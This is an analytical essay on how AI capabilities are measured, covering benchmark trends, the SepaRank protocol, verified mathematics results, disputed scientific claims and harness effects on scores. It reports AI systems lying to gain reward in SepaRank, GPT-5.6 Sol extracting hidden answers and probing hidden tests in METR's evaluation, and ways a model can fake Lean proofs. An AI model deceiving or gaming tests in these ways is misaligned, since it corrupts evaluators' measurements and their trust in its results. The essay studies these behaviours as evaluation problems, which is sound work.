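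Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. Adding them may have tilted the index's measure of general capability towards those skills, so that reasoning models seemed to pull away from the old trend. The new benchmarks also had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. METR's tasks similarly combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the switch between them falls at about the point where growth sped up. If these changes in the tests explain the speed-up in both measures, the two share a flaw, and each adds little support to the other. The critics consider this explanation plausible but far from proven.

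Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It examines four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the later data. Progress had accelerated on three of the four. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models usually fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The conclusion held when Epoch filled in the days between releases, which prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

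That check resolves the concern about release schedules but not the one about new benchmarks. Only one of the mathematics benchmarks that Epoch runs itself dates from before 2024, so the mathematics index could have the same fault as the main one.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch suggests this is because developers hadn't trained models for its set-up, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The critics see WeirdML as more like a control in an experiment, because it stayed the same while the other tests changed, and the result fits both explanations.

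Ho and colleagues' original study also gives some reason for caution. Their method for detecting an acceleration put the 2024 change at 1.95 times the earlier rate, just below their threshold of 2. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

A better test would run old and new models on one fixed, varied set of tasks, including some that no developer had trained for. That would remove the effect of new benchmarks, but the result would still depend on how the scale is spaced. Stretching the part of Epoch's scale below the 2024 bend to 15/8 of its length would remove the bend from the chart without changing the models' order. To say that capability itself accelerated, Epoch needs a reason to prefer its own spacing to the stretched one.

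Epoch also warns that the three measures that show acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have trained their models intensively. The evidence that models began improving faster in 2024 is good for this kind of work but much weaker for capability in general.

### Whether tests of different abilities differ

If one number summarises so many benchmarks, tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge may measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They adapted the convergent and discriminant checks that Freiesleben recommends, testing whether benchmarks for the same ability ranked the models more alike than benchmarks for different abilities did.

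Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark according to what its makers said it measured. Seventeen were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 were for safety, with labels such as bias and refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly to rank, and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

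Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models similarly, but benchmarks with different labels often did so just as closely. On average, a reasoning benchmark's ranking was about as close to a knowledge benchmark's as to another reasoning benchmark's. Only the summarisation benchmarks gave rankings distinct from those of the other groups.

Rankings discard a lot of detail, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they used 80% of the answers to estimate the models' abilities and then predicted the other 20%. They did this once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should give better predictions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer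 a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge improved predictions less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The last row, which compares refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, shows that the method can detect a real difference. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and a single ability predicted their answers poorly.

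Unlike capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some correlations were negative for refusal, safety detection and bias. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't infer that these tests are badly made.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When benchmarks were divided only by whether they use a language model as the judge, a shared label no longer predicted agreement.

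Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there's no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a better score may mean only that the model has improved at reading comprehension.

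### One ability or poor tests

The overlap between capability benchmarks has two natural explanations. The first, Spearman's, is that models may have a general ability that affects their performance on everything. If so, no test could separate reasoning from knowledge very cleanly. A general ability would also explain the positive correlations in Zhu's data and how well Epoch's formula fits.

The second explanation is that the tests are poor at separating one ability from another. A question meant to test reasoning usually also requires a model to know some facts, understand English and put its answer in the right format. If every benchmark contains the same mixture, all of them will rank models in much the same way, whatever their makers call them. The influence of scoring formats supports this explanation, as does GPT-5's uneven profile in the AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues. Tests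 that target the right abilities can show that a model is far better at some than at others, so a general factor calculated from one set of tests can't be assumed to hold for other tests.

A wide range of model sizes can also produce a correlation between tests by itself. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age, not because one ability explains both. The open models that Desai and colleagues analyzed ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With a range that wide, the large models will outscore the small ones on almost any two tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove this general difference, and suggest that later work remove it to see whether reasoning and knowledge then separate.

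Zhu tried something similar, using release date as a rough equivalent of age. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted, this fell to 59.6%, so the general factor was still large. The correction is only partial, because developers release small and large models in the same month. When an earlier study by Kearns adjusted for how much models had been scaled up, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

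Zhu's other test points to more than one ability. Zhu predicted models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, first using the general factor alone and then using three factors. The four benchmarks of main interest, which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, didn't form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted them better than one did. The improvement was small. Using three factors reduced the error by 0.037, on a scale where predicting the average score for every model would give an error of about 1. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, one factor did better than three. Still, the main result suggests that the single number leaves out some real differences between models.

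These studies don't show which explanation is right, because both predict positive correlations. Researchers could test the explanations more convincingly by training copies of one model on different material, for example only mathematics or only facts, and seeing which scores rise. If there is one general ability, the gains should spread widely. Researchers could also write reasoning questions about invented facts that no model could already know, and knowledge questions that need no reasoning. If the current overlap comes from poor tests, scores on these new benchmarks should correlate less.

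A launch page with high scores for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension provides less evidence than it seems to, because a reader who had seen one score could have guessed the other two.

### Letting models write the questions

All these methods except Elo need someone to write questions that the best models can't all answer, which gets harder as the models improve. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han et al., 2026) proposes getting the models to write them. The simplest way would be a duel in which two models set each other problems, but someone would have to decide which answers were right. The model setting a problem could also cheat, for example by asking the other to guess a number it had chosen, or by multiplying two enormous primes and asking for the factors.

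Their alternative, SepaRank, has no judge:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers and secretly commits to one of them.
2. The other models, the solvers, each report a probability that the proposer chose the first answer.
3. Each solver gets a penalty equal to the squared distance between its probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the proposer chose the first answer and 0 if it chose the second.
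4. The proposer's reward is larger the more the solvers' probabilities differ from one another.

A solver that reports 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the result is 1 and 0.81 if it is 0. Always reporting 0.5 guarantees a penalty of 0.25. A sensible solver reports 0.5 when asked what number someone is thinking of, so the solvers all agree and the proposer earns nothing. The proposer earns more by asking whether France has a land border with Brazil. It does, through French Guiana, and models that know this will give very different probabilities from models that think only of Europe. If three solvers say 0.9 and two say 0.1, the variance of their answers is about 0.15. The idea is that a proposer needs to understand what other models know and how they think to find such questions.

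Han and colleagues tried this with eleven models from five companies. In every round, each model set one question for five of the others. In one version of the game, the question was a short computer program whose output the solvers had to predict, and in the other it was written in ordinary language. They ran ten games of each version, with twenty rounds per game. A model's final score gave equal weight to setting questions and answering them. To save money, they ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

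GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came top in both versions, and the much older GPT-4o-mini came last. Its average penalty was 0.388, worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks. For single benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.95 for WinoGrande to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. In another run, where the models could reason before answering, the scores correlated at 0.95 with a general factor calculated from the benchmarks. Han and colleagues warn that all these estimates are imprecise because they could afford only a few games.

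The protocol can reward proposers for lying, because solvers have to predict the answer that the proposer committed to, even if it is false. In the program version, running the program reveals whether the committed answer was true. 87% were, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much as the true ones. A solver that trusts the proposer and works out the program's output correctly will be confidently wrong about a false commitment, while a suspicious solver will hedge, so a lie easily creates disagreement. GPT-5.5, the highest scorer, was also the least honest, and alternated true and false answers to questions of the same type. Claude Opus 4.8 gave true answers 97.5% of the time and usually added comments explaining how its programs worked. It placed lower than its benchmark results would suggest.

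Solvers need intelligence to anticipate deception, but a proposer that doesn't lie may still be capable of lying. In that case SepaRank records how the model behaved, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit on what it can do. Han and colleagues could penalise false commitments when the question is a program, since a computer can check the output. For ordinary questions they would need a judge, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

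SepaRank is meant to work without human-written questions, but the main evidence for it is its correlation with existing benchmarks, which are made of human-written questions. Those benchmarks are serving as the external reference, and most people would have blamed SepaRank if it had disagreed with them. If the benchmarks are poor measures of intelligence, a method that agrees with them is probably a poor measure too.

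The history of temperature measurement suggests a defence of SepaRank. People came to trust thermoscopes because they agreed with the senses, then relied on them where the senses fell short. SepaRank could similarly earn some trust by agreeing with benchmarks where they still work, then replace them where they don't. But two instruments can agree over the range where people calibrated them and diverge beyond it, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did at high temperatures.

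Agreement with benchmarks over the range where they still work is only weak evidence for SepaRank, though. Any reasonable method should place GPT-5.5 above GPT-4o-mini, and a few easy comparisons like this can produce a high correlation among eleven models. The closest match was with WinoGrande, which is so easy that Ho and colleagues expected even models from 2024 to get nearly everything right. A test that easy can't confirm SepaRank's ordering of the strongest models, which is what people would need it for.

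Han and colleagues could learn more by repeating the games with different opponents and checking whether the leading models keep their places. This would be Regnault's test of comparability, which needs no outside standard. But a stable ranking would still only show which models are better at this game. To find out whether the leading models are better at anything else, researchers would have to test them on problems whose answers don't depend on what other models do.

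## Results that can be checked in the world

If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for fifty years, they can check the proof without defining "intelligence" or comparing the model with people or other models. A forecast that comes true, a new enzyme and a program that people use seem to offer the same kind of evidence.

But "the model proved the theorem" combines several claims. The proof has to be correct. It also has to be new, because otherwise the model may have repeated something from its training data. The ideas have to come from the model and not from the person prompting it. How much the success shows about the model also depends on its cost and on how many other attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made most of these points and said that successes are announced but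 failures are not.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow, and they sometimes miss mistakes. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules.

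The kernel checks that the proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "(n − 5) + 5 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 5 when n is 3, even though it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A claim that a model produced a verified disproof of this statement could be true without the model having discovered anything.

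Real problems can be ambiguous too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI agent that attempted a problem about the "density" of certain sets. The agent disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third.

Fortunately, a theorem's formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof. OpenAI has published a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which makes it hard to hide a trick in the statement.

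A model can also cheat inside the proof. It might leave a placeholder where a step should be, add the conclusion as an axiom, or redefine a term to make the statement trivial. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, is designed to stop this. It checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy, with the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, in isolation from the model's own files.

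Even then, the guarantee covers only the Lean code, not the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the guarantee covers only the one written in Lean.

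The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence that an argument is wrong. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane with an 18-page argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

### Ten problems that GPT-5 did not solve

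A correct proof may not be new. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. "Open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and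 deleted most of the posts.

Checking the solutions in Lean would not have revealed this error, because they were presumably correct. Spotting it required someone who knew where the label "open" came from. GPT-5's work was still useful, because finding a forgotten paper under unfamiliar terminology can save a mathematician a lot of time, but that is a different ability from the one Weil announced.

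Bloom quickly rejected this result, which makes his opinion of later ones more persuasive. He and Adamczewski call AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the one about distances, a "watershed moment". They also say that many of the other Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques.

### A fixed list and a fixed budget

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection". The computation needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at an earlier model's prices, according to the announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent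 money on without solving them.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply that missing number. From the 652 problems still open on his site, Bloom picked 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers. It succeeds if Comparator accepts its Lean proof of the conjecture or of the conjecture's negation.

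A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none.

Two successes against none could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra many more times, less systematically and sometimes with larger budgets. These are all the conjectures it solved in any attempt:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
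| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems on every attempt, for less than $300 each time, so its lead over the other models on them probably isn't luck. The last two rows show that one attempt can mislead. Someone who saw only the success on problem 571 would not know that two other attempts failed.

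Failed attempts account for most of the cost of a solution. In the benchmark run, Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247, close to the average of $200 per result that OpenAI gave for its ten. But with a limit of $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, the expected cost of solving one of these problems is about $10,000, roughly forty times as much. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computation and produced five solutions.

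The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of money while translating it into Lean. The list also reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, for instance, so one new idea about them could raise the score by ten percentage points.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of the solutions together, as part of a much larger release.

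### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. This time it also said how many problems it had posed to the model, about 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if some of the proofs are wrong.

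About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta function result is better supported than most, because its statement is short and someone has separately replicated the Lean check.

Human readers have to check the other results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, partly because few had been read closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are right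 or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

An earlier test shows why a developer's confidence can't replace checking. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose organisers had solved the problems but not published the solutions. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback suggested that at least five of the model's proofs were likely correct, but OpenAI had to abandon another that it had been confident about.

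Mathematicians could estimate the error rate without reading everything. If they picked 30 of the unformalised results at random and found no serious errors, the share with serious errors would probably be below 10%, because a higher share would put at least one in a sample of that size more than 95% of the time. But some of the papers are very hard to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

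Outside endorsement has been limited. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's view that the release was the start of a process, as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

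How much people helped is even harder to check. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and it says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But according to Leech and colleagues, it released prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model. Some mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of the more specialised questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. That would be impressive, but it would make the 4,000 hard to interpret as a denominator, since a model that writes its own questions can write ones that suit it.

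The dispute over Navier–Stokes is more serious. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle the dispute because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

OpenAI has handled its later results differently. It announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and released both the argument and a Lean version. Three complexity theorists will lead the checking, and two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it, so other mathematicians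 can't check it for now.

### Anthropic's enzymes

No program can check a scientific discovery the way Lean checks a proof. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one unusual enzyme. Anthropic named the system ART and compared it to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools.

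Other biologists can look for the same pattern in the DNA, but finding it would not establish what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. The work had not been peer reviewed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote only that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, yet shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement.

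Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. He told The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that more than a year earlier the group had already made what Anthropic called Claude's key contribution. The group had not published its findings but had used Claude regularly. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

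Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If both accounts are true, Mestre found the system first and Claude later found it independently. Mestre would deserve the credit, but the evidence about Claude's ability would be about as good as if nobody had seen the system before. It might even be better, because a second group's work would support the finding. If Mestre's drafts did reach the training data, Claude may have recognised a pattern it had already read about. The case would then be more like that of GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, except that there was no published paper for a critic to point to.

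Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can't tell which of these happened. To help settle this, Anthropic could repeat the search several times with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts. If that model also found ART, his concern would largely disappear. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model is also likely to be less capable. Repeated searches would also show how often 950 agents find anything worth announcing, which can't be estimated from one success. Anthropic could also publish the exact prompts, which The Irish Times says the company did not describe.

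### Forecasts

Forecasting tests avoid leaked answers because the model gives the probability of an event before it happens, so its training text cannot contain the result. They also need no expert judges if the question is clear enough for everyone to agree on what happened.

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It averages, over many questions, the same squared penalty that SepaRank gives its solvers, and it rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is

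p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Because the first part varies from question to question, scores on different questions aren't comparable. Someone who correctly gives each coin toss a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, while someone who gives 2% to a long list of events that each have a 5% chance scores about 0.05.

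Separating good forecasters takes many questions. Suppose every event on a list has a 70% chance, and one model forecasts 70% each time while another forecasts 60%. The first model's expected advantage is 0.01 per question. After 20 independent questions, the worse model would be ahead about 23% of the time. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error after about 340 questions. Real questions are rarely independent, since one election or one war can decide dozens of them, so the number needed in practice is higher.

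Selection can spoil even this test. If 1,024 programs guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right. Its owner could then publish a perfect, verified record of genuine forecasts. Tournament organisers can prevent this by registering all entrants in advance and reporting all their scores.

A model can also score very well on forecasts by copying the odds from a betting market, but most of the skill then belongs to the people trading there. To find out what the model adds, testers have to compare each forecast with the market's odds at the time, or cut off the model's access to those odds.

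### Effects on real work

Employers care more about whether AI gets more useful work done than about its feats. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) covers research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different stages of one process, but a developer could advertise the first while a critic quotes the last. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes only this part faster, by a factor of 2.8 (the 180% increase). The total time then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. So an AI system could be very good at writing code and still have a modest effect on finished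 software, because people also have to decide what to build, then test and review it.

Downloads reflect the model's abilities even less directly. If developers release 30% more software but users have no more time or need for it, total downloads may not change, however good the new programs are. Downloads could also stay flat because the extra releases are worse or less wanted than the old ones, and readers can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

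Output from real work is a good check on claims about economic value, but a less precise check on claims about capability because it measures the combined performance of model, worker and organisation. The same model may do much more for a firm that has reorganised around it. Output from real work also accounts for drawbacks that a benchmark leaves out, such as the time people spend correcting the model. It averages over successes and failures, so readers don't need to know how many attempts went unreported.

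### From verified feats to general claims

One success can refute a claim that something never happens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results on the distance problem and others like it "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. A counterexample to a conjecture that experts had worked on for decades is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written.

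It is much harder to infer what a model can usually do from a list of its successes. Suppose two developers each announce ten solved problems, with a correct Lean proof for each. If one tried 20 problems and the other tried 4,000, their success rates are 50% and 0.25%, but their announcements could be identical. Checking the proofs more carefully would not reveal the difference, because the missing information is how many problems each developer failed to solve.

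Selection also affects how hard the solved problems look. A problem that has been open for decades could be very deep, or it could have a short solution that everyone overlooked. A model that tries thousands of such problems will mostly solve the second kind, but the announcement will give each problem's age, which makes them all sound deep. Bloom chose his 68 problems in advance, so nobody could fill the list with ones that had already turned out to be easy. He and Adamczewski accept that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions.

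The feats, like the measures behind Epoch's finding of faster progress, come mostly from fields where a computer can check the answer and developers can train intensively. They are a poor guide to fields such as management, where feedback is slow and people dispute what counts as a good result. Even within mathematics, FrontierMath Erdős tests only whether a model can answer a question someone else has asked. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

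To support a general claim, someone has to define the population of tasks it covers, draw a fair sample and report every result. This raises the problem of choosing tasks again, which a proof checker can't solve. Verifying a feat avoids the need for a theory of intelligence only if the claim is limited to that feat.

Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. With the full list of 4,000, mathematicians could compare the failures with the successes and see whether the model fails in particular fields, on the most famous problems, or more or less at random. They could also test the next model on the failed problems, which nobody chose with that model in mind.

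## How published scores mislead, and how outsiders can check them

A launch page consists mostly of benchmark scores, which readers can't check the way a mathematician checks a proof. Outsiders, meaning anyone who has only what the developer publishes or sells, can still learn a good deal about whether the scores are misleading. Scores tend to mislead in a few familiar ways, most of which leave evidence.

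### Mismatched harnesses

After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the fair score to compare with Sol's 7.8%.

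OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains why the harness affects the score so much. The standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them. Once the record of a game passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that its own products use. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary. Sol's score nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

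| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Because of the gap in the table, nobody can say exactly how far Astra improved on Sol when both keep their reasoning. If Sol's semi-private score also tripled, it would be about 23%, and Astra's lead would be 77 points instead of the 92 in the popular comparison.

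ARC Prize treats its two figures as measuring different things. The 62.7% measures how Astra compares with other models when all of them get the same minimal interface. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays when it has the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets in ChatGPT. The effort setting hardly mattered with those features, since Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

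The natural check is to run every model in the same harness. Outsiders can do this on the public games, since the features OpenAI used are documented and open to any paying developer. But it is expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra on the semi-private games cost $17,000 to $50,000 each.

Testing every model in the same harness, the software around the model, can still be unfair. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it may handicap them more than a rival's models. But if each developer brings its own harness, readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness. TNW mentions a harness from Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. It would be better to run all the models in both kinds of harness, because a lead that appears in both doesn't depend on which kind is used.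 ARC Prize now plans to publish both results.

Companies also differ in which questions they count. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 problems, OpenAI for a long time reported scores on 477 of them, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 67% on all 500 if the model failed the other 23. Readers can catch this by checking the footnotes for the number of questions.

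### What counts as a success

Sometimes the set-up is clear but the scoring rule isn't. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

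| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row covers the same model and the same attempts, yet the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do honestly, since it might have solved some of those tasks if no shortcut had been available. Counting cheating as success overstates Sol's honest ability. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

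METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

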